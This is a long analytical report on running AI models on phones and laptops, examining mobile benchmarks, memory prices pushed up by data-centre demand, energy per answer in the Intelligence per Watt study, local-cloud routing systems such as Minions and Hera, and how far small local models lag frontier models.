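The iPhone used 5% of its battery on the 20 essays, which totalled about 16,000 tokens. At that rate, a full charge would cover about 400 essays, which is plenty for someone who occasionally wants an email rewritten. But a reasoning model can use 16,000 tokens on one hard question. A larger model would also drain the battery faster, since the phone has to move more data for each token.

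### The Artificial Analysis phone benchmark

In August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis began to publish scores for models that fit on phones. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* admits any model that fits in 8 GB after quantisation, including the cache for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens. The firm tests versions stored at 4 bits or fewer, as a phone would run them. The score is a simple average of five tests:

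- BFCL: choosing and using software tools, and declining when no tool fits
- IFBench: following precise instructions, such as word counts
- AA-Omniscience: recalling facts, and admitting ignorance instead of guessing
- GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions
- MATH-500: competition mathematics for high-school students

Liquid AI measures speed separately on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra, both with 12 GB of memory. The timed task is reading a 1,024-token prompt and writing a 256-token reply. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports the launch results for the iPhone, where 33 of the 41 versions ran successfully. Two models tied for first with 63 points out of 100. The table compares them with a larger reasoning model and the mixture-of-experts model described above.

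| Model | Score | Time for the 256-token task | Score with one minute of writing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B (Liquid AI) | 63 | 8.0 seconds | 38 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (Nanbeige) | 63 | 21.4 seconds | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning (Alibaba) | 61 | Over 25 seconds | 14 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B (Liquid AI) | 58 | 5.7 seconds | 47 |

The first two columns of figures come from tests with different token limits, so the 21 seconds a question is not the time Nanbeige's model needs to earn its 63 points. For the main score, a model can use about 16,000 tokens for the question and answer together, while the timing task covers only 256 tokens of output. Nanbeige's model writes 14 tokens a second on the iPhone, so an answer that used the full allowance would take about 19 minutes. In one minute of writing, it produces about 850 tokens and usually has not finished reasoning.

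The one-minute score is the better guide to what a phone can do for someone waiting for an answer. LFM2.5-8B-A1B leads on that score, with 47. The main score is more relevant to work a phone could do overnight while charging. Even then, 16,000 tokens is generous, because Artificial Analysis notes that the limit on real phones is often below 4,000.

In the individual tests, phone models did much better on mathematics, science and tool use than on factual questions. Nanbeige's model got 96% in mathematics, and the best results were 79% in science and 77% in tool use, which agents depend on. But no model that ran on the iPhone answered more than 15% of the factual questions correctly. A model with a few gigabytes of parameters cannot store much of what people look up, so a phone will still need a search engine, and therefore a server, for many everyday questions.

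LFM2.5-2.6B tied for first place because it usually declined to answer when it lacked a fact, which half of the AA-Omniscience score rewards. On the other four tests alone, Nanbeige's model and two models with 9 billion parameters would all have scored higher. Declining is useful in an assistant, but the equal weighting is a choice, and different weights would change the order.

Liquid AI's role is a more serious concern, because it designed and runs the speed test and makes two of the four models in the table, including the leader on the one-minute score. Artificial Analysis runs the quality tests itself and has checked Liquid AI's method. The software is public, so a rival could repeat the measurements. LFM2.5-8B-A1B is also as fast as one would expect from its small number of active parameters. It is harder to explain why LFM2.5-2.6B finishes the timing task in well under half the time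 of Nanbeige's model, which is nominally only slightly larger. The two designs may differ in ways that affect speed, or the software may suit one better. Measurements by a firm with no model in the ranking would help settle this.

The test conditions also favour the phones. Liquid AI clamps a powered cooler to the back of each phone, keeps the phone connected to a charger and waits for it to cool before each run. It warns that these laboratory measurements do not represent ordinary use. Under full load, the hottest part of the Galaxy's processor reaches its 105°C limit within two to four seconds, even with the cooler on.

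The results may also understate what phones can do because they exclude the neural processing unit, a part of the chip in recent phones designed for AI. Liquid AI left it out because the available software supported too few of the models. In *Limitations and Future Directions*, Liquid AI explains that the iPhone runs models on its graphics processor and the Galaxy on its main processor, so the benchmark cannot show which phone has the better hardware. Better software for the neural unit should help phones read prompts faster, but it would do less to speed up writing, which depends on memory bandwidth.

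### How much memory phones have

Both test phones are expensive models with more memory than most phones. The research firm Counterpoint found that the average phone sold in December 2025 had 8.4 GB, up from 7.4 GB a year earlier (MacTech, 2026). Apple's average was almost 10 GB, and phones costing $600 or more averaged about 11 GB. For 2026, TrendForce expected 12 GB in most high-end phones, 8 GB in mid-range phones and about 4 GB in low-end phones (*Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production*, 2026).

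The benchmark's 8 GB rule therefore allows models that would fill nearly all the memory of an average new phone. The two heaviest models on the iPhone used 6.9 GB of its 12 GB, which left little room for other apps. If a phone can spare half its memory for AI, and the cache and software take a quarter of that, an 8 GB phone has 3 GB left for parameters. That is enough for 6 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while a 4 GB phone has room for 3 billion. LFM2.5-2.6B, which needed 2.3 GB in total on the iPhone, would fit comfortably on the 8 GB phone but would exceed the 2 GB that the 4 GB phone could spare.

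Most people use phones they bought in earlier years, when the average was lower. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, also from DeepLearning.AI, says that Apple's 20-billion-parameter model runs only on the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air, which excludes every older iPhone. A software company can put a new model on its servers and offer it to all its users the same day, but a phone maker whose model needs 12 GB has to wait for customers to replace their phones.

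That wait is getting longer. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, estimated in *記憶體漲價衝擊 2026年前三季全球手機出貨年減14% 品牌新機布局策略兩極化* (2026) that phone shipments fell 14% in the first three quarters of 2026 from a year earlier, and attributed the fall to weak demand and rising memory prices. If people normally keep a phone for four years, a fall of that size means about 21% of phones are replaced in a year instead of 25%.

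### How data centres are making phone memory scarce

Phone memory prices rose by 70% or more in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, after several quarters of steep increases. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported TrendForce's forecast that the price of ordinary DRAM, the type of memory chip that holds a running model, would rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter.

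Counterpoint estimates that DRAM sold for an average of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, or about $15 per gigabyte (cited in 황, 2026, *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑*). At that price, the 2 GB that a 4-billion-parameter model occupies costs about $30, and an upgrade from 12 GB to 16 GB costs about $60. The average covers all kinds of DRAM, so a phone maker's actual price will differ, but it gives an idea of what local AI now adds to the cost of a phone. Counterpoint also found that memory, including storage, had risen from 20% to 54% of the cost of a cheap phone's parts in a year.

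Phone makers have raised prices and cut specifications. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expected the average phone to cost $581 in 2026, 27.6% more than in 2025. Gibson (2026), in *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices*, reported that Google had raised the price of its Pixel 11 phones and reduced the base memory of the Pro models from 16 GB to 12 GB. The memory cut is notable because Google has promoted AI on its phones as heavily as any other company. IDC (2025) had predicted in December that top models would probably stay at 12 GB.

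Cheap phones are worse off because a cost that is manageable on a $1,200 phone may eliminate the profit on a $200 one. The research firm Omdia forecast that shipments of phones above $400 would grow by 5.7% in 2026, while shipments of cheaper phones would fall sharply (reported in Rao, 2026, *Thanks, AI companies*).

Average memory per phone is still growing. TrendForce expected it to reach 8.5 GB in 2026, 10% more than in 2025, but part of that increase comes from makers producing fewer of the cheapest phones. If the 14% fall in shipments lasts all year, total memory in new phones will fall by about 5%.

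Demand from data centres is the main reason for the shortage. Gibson reported, citing a GlobalData analysis, that companies building AI data centres buy memory in huge quantities, pay premium prices and sign contracts for several years. Thompson observed that manufacturers have moved production to suit these buyers. The Taiwanese journalist 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, relayed TrendForce's finding that manufacturers were still shifting capacity towards servers in the fourth quarter, which kept supplies for phones tight even though phone production was shrinking. Since memory prices rose while phone production fell, phone buyers cannot be the cause.

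Data centres pay the higher prices too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory and storage chips would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. But those companies spread the cost over many users, while phone memory reserved for a model serves one person for perhaps a few minutes a day. The same price increase therefore adds far more to the cost of each answer on a phone than in a data centre.

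In 2026, data centres are therefore taking memory away from phones and slowing the move to local AI that Srinivas and Baker described. This effect may reinforce itself. TrendForce expects phone makers to respond to expensive memory by relying more on cloud services, which would send more requests to the data centres whose demand raised memory prices.

Forecasts differ on when the shortage will end. Samsung, which makes both memory and phones, expects supply to remain tight through 2028. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported that TrendForce forecast small price increases throughout 2027. TrendForce lowered its outlook for 2027 a week later and, according to *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) on the Japanese site すまほん!!, now expects contract prices to start falling in early 2028 if growth in server shipments slows.

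A slowdown in data-centre construction would make memory cheaper, and phone makers could then afford to install more of it. Until then, cheap local AI depends mainly on developers fitting better models into the memory that phones already have. For the next year or two, a large shift of AI to phones is more likely to follow a slump in data-centre construction than to cause one, and even then people would take several years to replace their old phones.

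## Measurements of how much AI work local models can do, and at what energy cost

Klement based his warning to the hyperscalers on *Intelligence per Watt*. For it, Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions, measuring the quality of the answers and the electricity used to produce them. Together AI sells access to open-weight models in data centres, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate what laptops can do.

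The study counted a model as local if it had no more than 20 billion active parameters, with no limit on total size. The strongest local model tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, has about 120 billion parameters, which take up 60 GB at 4 bits each. The researchers ran it on a Mac Studio desktop with 128 GB of memory. The results for smaller models are a better guide to what ordinary laptops and phones can do.

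### How the study graded a million answers

Half of the questions were real prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, taken from WildChat. After the researchers removed duplicates, non-English prompts and very long ones, 47% of the remaining prompts concerned arts, design, entertainment or media, and 18% concerned computing or mathematics. The other half were harder questions from NaturalReasoning, mostly in science, mathematics and computing. Two multiple-choice exams, MMLU Pro and SuperGPQA, added another 38,500 questions. Every test was a single question and answer, with no follow-up, web search or other tools.

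For the reasoning questions, GPT-4o decided whether each answer matched the dataset's reference answer. Chat prompts rarely have one correct answer, so a judge model compared each local reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. The local model succeeded if its reply was at least as good. Saad-Falcon and colleagues name GPT-4o as this judge in one passage and Qwen3-235B in another. If the judge was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing other models' replies with its own.

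The chat scores do not separate strong models from weaker ones very well. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, won or tied on 81.9% of chat prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so on 89.2%. But on the reasoning questions, GPT-5 got 82.9% right and GPT-OSS-120B got 65.0%. Everyday chat may need so little ability that both models are good enough, which would favour on-device AI. But the judge may also have failed to recognise the better answer.

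### From 23% to 71% in two years

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured progress by running each year's best local model on a powerful local machine of the time.

| Year | Best local model | Machine and memory | Questions handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000, 24 GB | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada, 48 GB | 48.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max, 128 GB | 71.3% |

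Some of this growth came from using a bigger model on a bigger machine, as the best model's total size rose about 15-fold between 2024 and 2025. At a constant size, the gain was smaller. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model with the same number of parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, handled 57.5%, which is 9 points more than Llama-3.1-8B handled the year before. GPT-OSS-120B handled 23 points more. Qwen3-4B handled 49.3%, so in one year developers had matched the 2024 result with a model half the size. Gains at small sizes matter more for phones, whose memory is growing slowly.

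### Why 88.7% is an upper bound

The study's best-known figure is that local models can handle 88.7% of questions. A question counts as handled if at least one of the local models answered it well. To achieve this in practice, a user would need all the models installed and a router that always picked a model that would answer well, before any had answered. The best single model handled 71%, and Qwen3-14B, which fits on many laptops, handled about 60%.

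Picking the best of many models' answers also counts lucky guesses as successes. Each question in MMLU Pro has ten options, so a model that guesses has a 10% chance of being right. If ten models guessed independently, at least one would be right 65% of the time. Real models' guesses are not independent, but luck probably explains some of the rise on this exam from 80.4% for GPT-OSS-120B alone to 93.4% for the best answer from all the local models.

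The same method makes local models look better than cloud models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that choosing the best local model for each question beat the best cloud results on three of the four tests. But each of those cloud results came from a single model, either GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the local side had many attempts at each question and the cloud side had one.

Another of the study's tables gives a lower upper bound of 80.7% overall. In that table, 98.4% of the chat prompts but only 63.0% of the reasoning questions were solved by at least one local model. The 63.0% is hard to reconcile with the 88.3% for reasoning that contributes to the headline figure. The study's simulation of savings uses 80.7%, which seems the safer number.

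The difficulty of a question mattered more than its subject. In architecture and engineering, at least one local model handled 98.9% of chat prompts but only 40.8% of reasoning questions. The researchers sorted a sample of roughly 800 reasoning questions by the size of model needed to solve them. On the hardest sixth, local models answered 3.3% correctly in 2023 and 4.7% in 2025. This result is partly due to the sorting, because the researchers put questions in that group when current models failed them. On the next hardest group, the score rose from 7.9% to 31.7%, still far below the results for easier questions.

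The study's results suggest that a model running on an ordinary laptop can handle about 50–60% of single questions, and more if most of them are casual chat. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones of the same size should do better on the same questions.

### Energy per answer, and the gain from batching

The "intelligence per watt" of the title is a model's accuracy divided by the power it uses. Power is the rate of energy use, so this measure ignores how long a task takes and favours slow devices that draw little power. Accuracy per joule (one watt for one second) accounts for time as well, which can reverse the result. In one test running the same model on both machines, a Mac beat a data-centre server by a factor of 3.7 on accuracy per watt but lost by a factor of 3 on accuracy per joule.

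The table shows how many correct answers each machine produced for 100,000 joules. The B200 is an Nvidia data-centre chip.

| Model | Mac (M4 Max) | B200, one request at a time | B200, 64 requests at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.80 | 8.92 | 104.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.23 | 6.72 | 132.21 |

For Qwen3-8B, the B200 processing 64 requests at once produced about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as the Mac. The better chip accounts for a factor of 2.3 and batching for nearly 12. With 64 requests, the B200 drew 3.5 times as much power as with one but did about 40 times as much work. Since Qwen3-8B handled 57.5% of the questions, these figures imply about 15,100 joules per question on the Mac and 548 on the batched B200.

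The Mac's energy figure is probably too high. Dividing the model's accuracy by its listed accuracy per watt gives a power draw of about 353 watts. But Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists a maximum of 145 watts at the wall socket for an M4 Max model with 36 GB of memory. The 128 GB version may use somewhat more, but is unlikely to use more than twice as much. At 145 watts for the same 43 seconds, the Mac would use about 6,200 joules and the gap would shrink to 11-fold.

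The B200 figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the electricity used by cooling and the rest of the server, and because a data centre cannot always find 64 requests to run together. The true advantage is therefore likely to be below 28-fold, but only large errors would eliminate it. According to the study, the advantage on single requests comes from faster memory and parts designed for AI. Better laptop chips could reduce that part of the advantage, but not the part that comes from running many users' requests together.

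At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, a thousand answers cost about 84 cents in electricity, even at 15,100 joules each, so the user has little reason to care about the energy used. This supports jerryz's point about people who already own a capable computer. But if a billion people made the same choice, the extra electricity would be considerable.

Energy per question also depends heavily on the length of the model's answer. Alvarez and colleagues used a power meter to test a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on a MacBook's main processor. Each prompt used at most 0.16 watt-hours (576 joules) on the MacBook and at most 0.34 watt-hours on a Raspberry Pi. The MacBook figure is about a twenty-sixth of the Mac Studio figure for a model of the same size, but the MacBook cannot be that much more efficient. Its answers must have been much shorter, because it ran for only 13 seconds per prompt, while the Mac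 Studio, a much faster machine, ran for 43. Energy figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the models answered similar questions at similar length.

### The cost of fitting a model onto a smaller device

To measure the effects of quantisation, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested eight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits per parameter, using 10,000 questions from each of the reasoning set and the two exams. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, or about 2.5 points for each halving of the number of bits.

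They recommend choosing a larger model and quantising it heavily. On SuperGPQA, Qwen3-14B fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 49.0% at 4 bits, while Qwen3-4B scored 48.5% at 16 bits. The 4-bit Qwen3-14B and the 16-bit Qwen3-4B take up roughly the same memory, 7 GB and 8 GB respectively. The gain in accuracy is small, though, and the larger model needs more computation to read a long prompt.

They also ran Qwen3-4B on an iPhone 16 Pro, at 4 bits per parameter, and compared it with the same model on the Mac.

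| Device | Correct | Seconds per question | Watts | Joules per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 36.8 | 9.5 | 350 |
| Mac (M4 Max) | 44.5% | 3.5 | 240 | 840 |

The phone got about twice as many correct answers per joule as the Mac, but it took more than ten times as long and was less accurate. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the phone's limited memory and the way its software quantises the model. The Mac's listed power again exceeds Apple's maximum of 145 watts. If the Mac drew 145 watts, the phone would get only about a quarter more correct answers per joule.

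The study's claim that the phone is seven times as efficient per watt is unreliable, because an accuracy of 38% at 9.5 watts is 4 percentage points per watt, three times the listed value. The per-joule figures do follow from the accuracy, power and time in the same table. It is also unclear how the researchers ran a 16-bit version on the phone, since its parameters alone would fill the phone's entire 8 GB of memory.

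The phone gave 109 correct answers per 100,000 joules and the batched B200 gave 105, but these figures are not directly comparable because the phone answered different questions, which evidently took much less work. The Mac needed only 3.5 seconds for each of them, and a smaller model with fewer bits explains only part of that speed. A fair comparison would need the phone and a batched server to answer the same questions with the same model.

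### A small test of agents

The main study did not cover agents, but the researchers added 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that can use tools, and 80 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They compressed the open-weight models to fit the Mac's 128 GB of memory, then ran the same models on the Mac and on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

The best of these models, MiniMax-M2.5, completed 14.2% of the GAIA tasks on the Mac and 16.4% on the server. It completed 37.5% of the command-line tasks on the Mac and 39.7% on the server. With so few tasks, these differences could easily be chance, so compression seems to have done the model little harm. The Mac was about 11 times slower than the server and used two to three times as much energy. On either machine, the model failed about five out of six GAIA tasks, too many for anyone to want to rely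 on it. The researchers describe the test as a sanity check, and it included no closed frontier model, so it doesn't measure how much a user would lose by giving up the cloud.

### What the routing simulation assumes

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated routing 80.2 million queries, which they treated as a day's traffic, among five models. Four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters ran on Macs, and Qwen3-235B ran on data-centre chips that handled 16 requests at a time. They compared several routers with a system that sent every query to Qwen3-235B.

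| Router | Energy saved | Computation saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| 80% accurate | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| 60% accurate | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The 80%-accurate router's savings are 80% of the perfect router's. The simulated router's only mistake is to send an easy query to the large model, which wastes energy but still produces a good answer. A real router also leaves some difficult queries with smaller models that get them wrong. The study's finding that routing does not reduce quality therefore follows from the simulation's assumptions.

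A bigger problem with the energy savings is that the simulation seems to have left out most of the energy that the Macs would use. The perfect router moved 80.7% of queries to the Macs and saved 80.4% of the energy, so the simulation must have counted an average Mac answer as using less than half a percent of the energy of a data-centre answer. The study's own measurements imply that a Mac running Qwen3-8B uses 15,100 joules per question. For the ratio to hold, the large model would have to use around a kilowatt-hour per question, enough to run the Mac at full power for nearly seven hours.

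The cost savings do not depend on personal devices. The researchers took their prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers pay to use models on other companies' servers. A million tokens of output cost 88 cents from Qwen3-235B, 13.8 cents from Qwen3-8B and nothing from Qwen3-4B. If a provider sent 80.7% of its queries to Qwen3-8B instead of Qwen3-235B, its bill would fall by about 68%, with all the work still done in data centres.

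Most of the savings come from using small models, wherever they run. In the study, a router limited to the 4-billion-parameter model saved 63.5% of the energy on chat prompts, compared with 89.4% when it could use models of up to 20 billion parameters. On reasoning questions, the figures were 46.3% and 67.8%. In both cases, the smallest model alone achieved about 70% of the savings possible with the larger limit.

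The table gives a rough estimate of the energy a data centre would use if it served the small models itself, as a percentage of what it would use if the large model answered every query. The estimate assumes that Qwen3-8B answers the 80.7% of queries that small models can handle, that all queries are equally long, and that the data centre batches its requests as in the B200 test. The result depends on how much more energy the large model needs than Qwen3-8B on the same chips. Qwen3-235B has 22 billion active parameters, which suggests about 3 times as much, while the difference in price suggests about 6 times.

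| Energy the large model needs, relative to Qwen3-8B | Small model in the data centre | Small model on Macs, study's energy figure | Small model on Macs, at 145 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 46% | 762% | 323% |
| 6 times | 33% | 390% | 171% |
| 30 times | 22% | 94% | 50% |

Under these assumptions, a data centre that adopted small models would save half to two-thirds of the energy. Moving the same work to Macs would increase total energy use. The Macs would save energy only if the large model needed more than 28 times as much energy as Qwen3-8B, or more than 11 times at Apple's maximum power. Phones might do better than Macs, but only for the small models that fit on them.

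The simulation is more useful for estimating how much work could leave data centres, since their owners do not pay for electricity in people's homes. Even then, it compares local AI with a wasteful alternative. In the 6-times case, a provider with a good router could cut its energy use to 33% of the original by serving small models itself. Moving all the small-model work to personal devices would then cut it to 19%. The provider would lose most of its requests but only about two-fifths of its remaining work, or less if the difficult queries need longer answers.

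### Dividing one document between two models

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) paired a local model with a cloud model to answer questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents, instead of routing each query to a single model. Cloud providers charge for every token a model reads, so the cloud model, GPT-4o, was meant to answer without reading the document.

In the first method, the local model read the document and GPT-4o questioned it in a chat until GPT-4o had an answer. This was very cheap but often failed, because the small model handled long texts poorly and could not follow instructions with several parts. Splitting such instructions into separate requests improved its results by 56 percentage points in one test.

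The full Minions method therefore gives the local model only small jobs:

1. GPT-4o writes a short program that divides the document into pieces and pairs each piece with a simple instruction, such as to find the total revenue for 2015.
2. The local model works through these jobs on the user's machine. It gives a short answer with a citation, or declines if the piece contains nothing relevant.
3. GPT-4o reads the answers that remain and either replies to the user or sets another round of jobs.

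| Method | Correct | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 72.4% | 23.3 cents |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone, on the device | 44.4% | 0 |
| The two models chatting | 63.0% | 0.8 cents |
| Minions | 70.9% | 4.2 cents |

Minions achieved 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at 18% of the cloud cost. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the device, it scored 66.2%, compared with 21.3% for the Llama model alone. The local model could therefore do most of the reading even though it was too weak to answer the questions by itself.

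Narayan and colleagues counted the local work as free and did not measure its energy, so their result shows only that the cloud bill falls. The local model may have to read each part of the document several times with different instructions. However, Minions does let a laptop use batching, because it creates many small jobs at once that the laptop can process together, even with only one user. The researchers calculated that in some conditions the method would take at most five times as long as GPT-4o alone, but left a full test of speed for later.

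Ordinary search can provide some of the same savings. On the financial questions, a simple keyword search that sent GPT-4o at least 50 passages gave better results than sending it the whole document. A more advanced search roughly matched Minions on cost and quality. Search worked badly for summarising novels, where the relevant material is spread throughout the book. On that task, Minions came close to GPT-4o's quality while using 11,500 cloud tokens instead of 108,185.

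### Routing an agent's steps

The steps of an agent's task can vary greatly in difficulty. In *Hera*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 500-million-parameter router to choose between a local and a cloud model at each step. They began with tasks that the cloud model completed but the local one failed. They put the local model in the same situation as the cloud model at each step, recorded where it chose a different action, and trained the router to predict those steps. They then trained the router on whole tasks, favouring choices that led to success and, where success was about equal, choices that needed fewer calls to the cloud.

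| Test | Local model alone | Cloud model alone | With Hera | Hera's cloud cost, compared with cloud alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulation | 48.6% | 90.9% | 86.1% | 34% |
| Online shopping | 3.8% | 35.6% | 34.1% | 55% |
| Coding tasks across everyday apps | 0.6% | 22.6% | 19.7% | 71% |

On average, Hera achieved 92.5% of the cloud model's success rate and used the cloud for 46.3% of steps. The router's choices mattered, since sending a random half of the steps to the cloud gave a success rate of only 5.4% on the coding tasks.

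These results suggest that local AI is less independent than the single-question tests imply. The 7-billion-parameter local model could complete hardly any coding tasks alone, though it could do some of the steps when a stronger model did the rest. The saving was smaller on harder tests. Zhang and colleagues ran the local model on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. A phone would be much slower, and it would have to reprocess the results of earlier steps whenever the task returned from the cloud model.

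Other routers have done less well. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) includes a case study of routers that chose between a small local model and GPT-4o for each request in conversations about images. These routers improved quality only with longer waits and higher costs. *Local-Splitter* (2026) compared seven ways to reduce a coding agent's use of the cloud, but used a model with only 4 billion parameters in place of a cloud model. Its tests can show how many tokens stay on the device, but not whether the code would satisfy someone used to a frontier model.

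Some systems divide the work for reasons other than cost. In *PAAC* (2026), the local model identifies private information and keeps it from the cloud model, which does the reasoning. This protects users but leaves the heaviest computation in the data centre. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a later project by the Stanford group, uses a cloud model to improve the local setup, including the choice of model and the agent's instructions and tools. If this works well, the local setup will need the data centre only occasionally instead of for every task.

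Two of the researchers behind these projects, Saad-Falcon and Narayan, still expect data centres to be needed. Their paper *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026) describes the future of inference as "hybrid by design, local by default", with the cloud kept for work that needs it. Klement drew a much stronger conclusion from their results.

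## How far models on personal devices trail the strongest models

Small models improve every year, but so do frontier models. How much work moves to personal devices therefore depends partly on the lag between a frontier model reaching some level of ability and a model on a personal device matching it. A widely cited 2025 study estimated this lag at 6 to 12 months, while in July 2026 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage estimated that personal hardware was years behind the frontier.

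### The estimate of 6 to 12 months

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. Its main example of such a card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500.

The researchers first worked out how large a model each graphics card could hold at about 4 bits per parameter. On the RTX 5090, they set aside 6.6 GiB for the key-value cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GiB for other software, which left room for about 40 billion parameters. For the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, they set the limit at 28 billion. They then fitted separate straight lines to the scores of the best models within these limits and the scores of frontier models, and measured the average time between the two lines.

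| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests, then including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two replies people prefer | 12.4 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

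The first three measures overlap, so they do not confirm one another as strongly as they seem to. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with that warning, because it is the only measure based on people's preferences and it gave the longest lag. However, small models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena and frontier models 80, so that gap was closing.

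Hard questions can take more than the 8,000 tokens assumed here. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average, which would raise the cache to about 15 GiB. By the same arithmetic, the RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters. EXAONE and several other models in the comparison would not fit unless their developers found a way to shrink the cache.

### Whether the estimate still holds

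Epoch AI's list of its research, *Open-weight models*, runs to late October 2026 and includes no repeat of the study. Its newer estimates cover open-weight models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index. The lag had been about three months in October 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as widening slightly. In the autumn, Epoch AI found lags of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

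Four months may be a slight underestimate. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gains an average of 14 points a year on its index, so 8 points represent almost seven months of progress. Both figures are minimums for personal devices, because the leading open-weight models are far too large to run on them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 377 GB at 4 bits each, nearly 12 times the memory of an RTX 5090.

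Test results from April 2026 give a rough update for gaming cards. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that two models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored as well on its index as GPT-5 did at low and medium reasoning settings. Gemma appeared eight months after GPT-5, but because the comparison used those settings, the lag behind GPT-5 at full effort was longer. The small models were also much worse at recalling facts and avoiding false answers, scoring -42 and -45 on a test where GPT-5 scored -10. On agent tasks, however, Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5's medium setting by 55 to 46.

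Small models kept improving over the summer. The new Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size (Willison, 2026). The leader that month, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It is hard to tell how many months the 11-point gap represents because the index keeps changing. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already given agent work more weight in June, and a new version of the index followed in the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the same model 20 points because the tests are different.

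### Gaming cards, laptops and phones

Epoch AI's estimate is for models run on a $2,500 graphics card, which few people own. Yet *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (Epoch AI, 2025) described open models that run on a personal computer as accessible to "billions of people", which is true of some open models but not of those in the study.

Google's Gemma 4 family allows a fairer comparison between devices, because one developer made models for all of them. The table shows how long after a frontier model reached the same score each Gemma model was released, with scores rounded to the nearest percentage point. The Gemma scores come from Google DeepMind and the frontier scores from Epoch AI. Google released most of the family on 2 April 2026 and added the 12-billion-parameter model by June, so that model's lag is given as a range.

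| Model | Suitable device | Size at 4 bits | Lag on GPQA Diamond | Lag on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Gaming card | 15.4 GB | 12 months | 12 months |
| Gemma 4 12B | Laptop | 6 GB | 13–16 months | 17–20 months |
| Gemma 4 E4B | High-end phone | 4 GB | 19 months | 25 months |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Phone | 2.6 GB | 25 months | 25 months |

A new phone in April 2026 could therefore run a model about as good at exam questions as the best models of 2024. Brundage's "years" is a fair description of that gap, and Epoch AI's "6 to 12 months" is still roughly right for a gaming card. The real lags are probably a little longer than those in the table, because developers tend to report slightly higher test results than independent testers do. The lag is also longer for people with older devices.

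### When GPT-4o-level scores reached a phone

The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz wrote in April 2026 that Gemma 4 E4B "matches GPT-4o and runs entirely on your phone". OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so if he is right, GPT-4o's abilities took just under 23 months to reach a phone. Google's *Gemma 4* confirms that E4B and the smaller E2B can run on phones without an internet connection.

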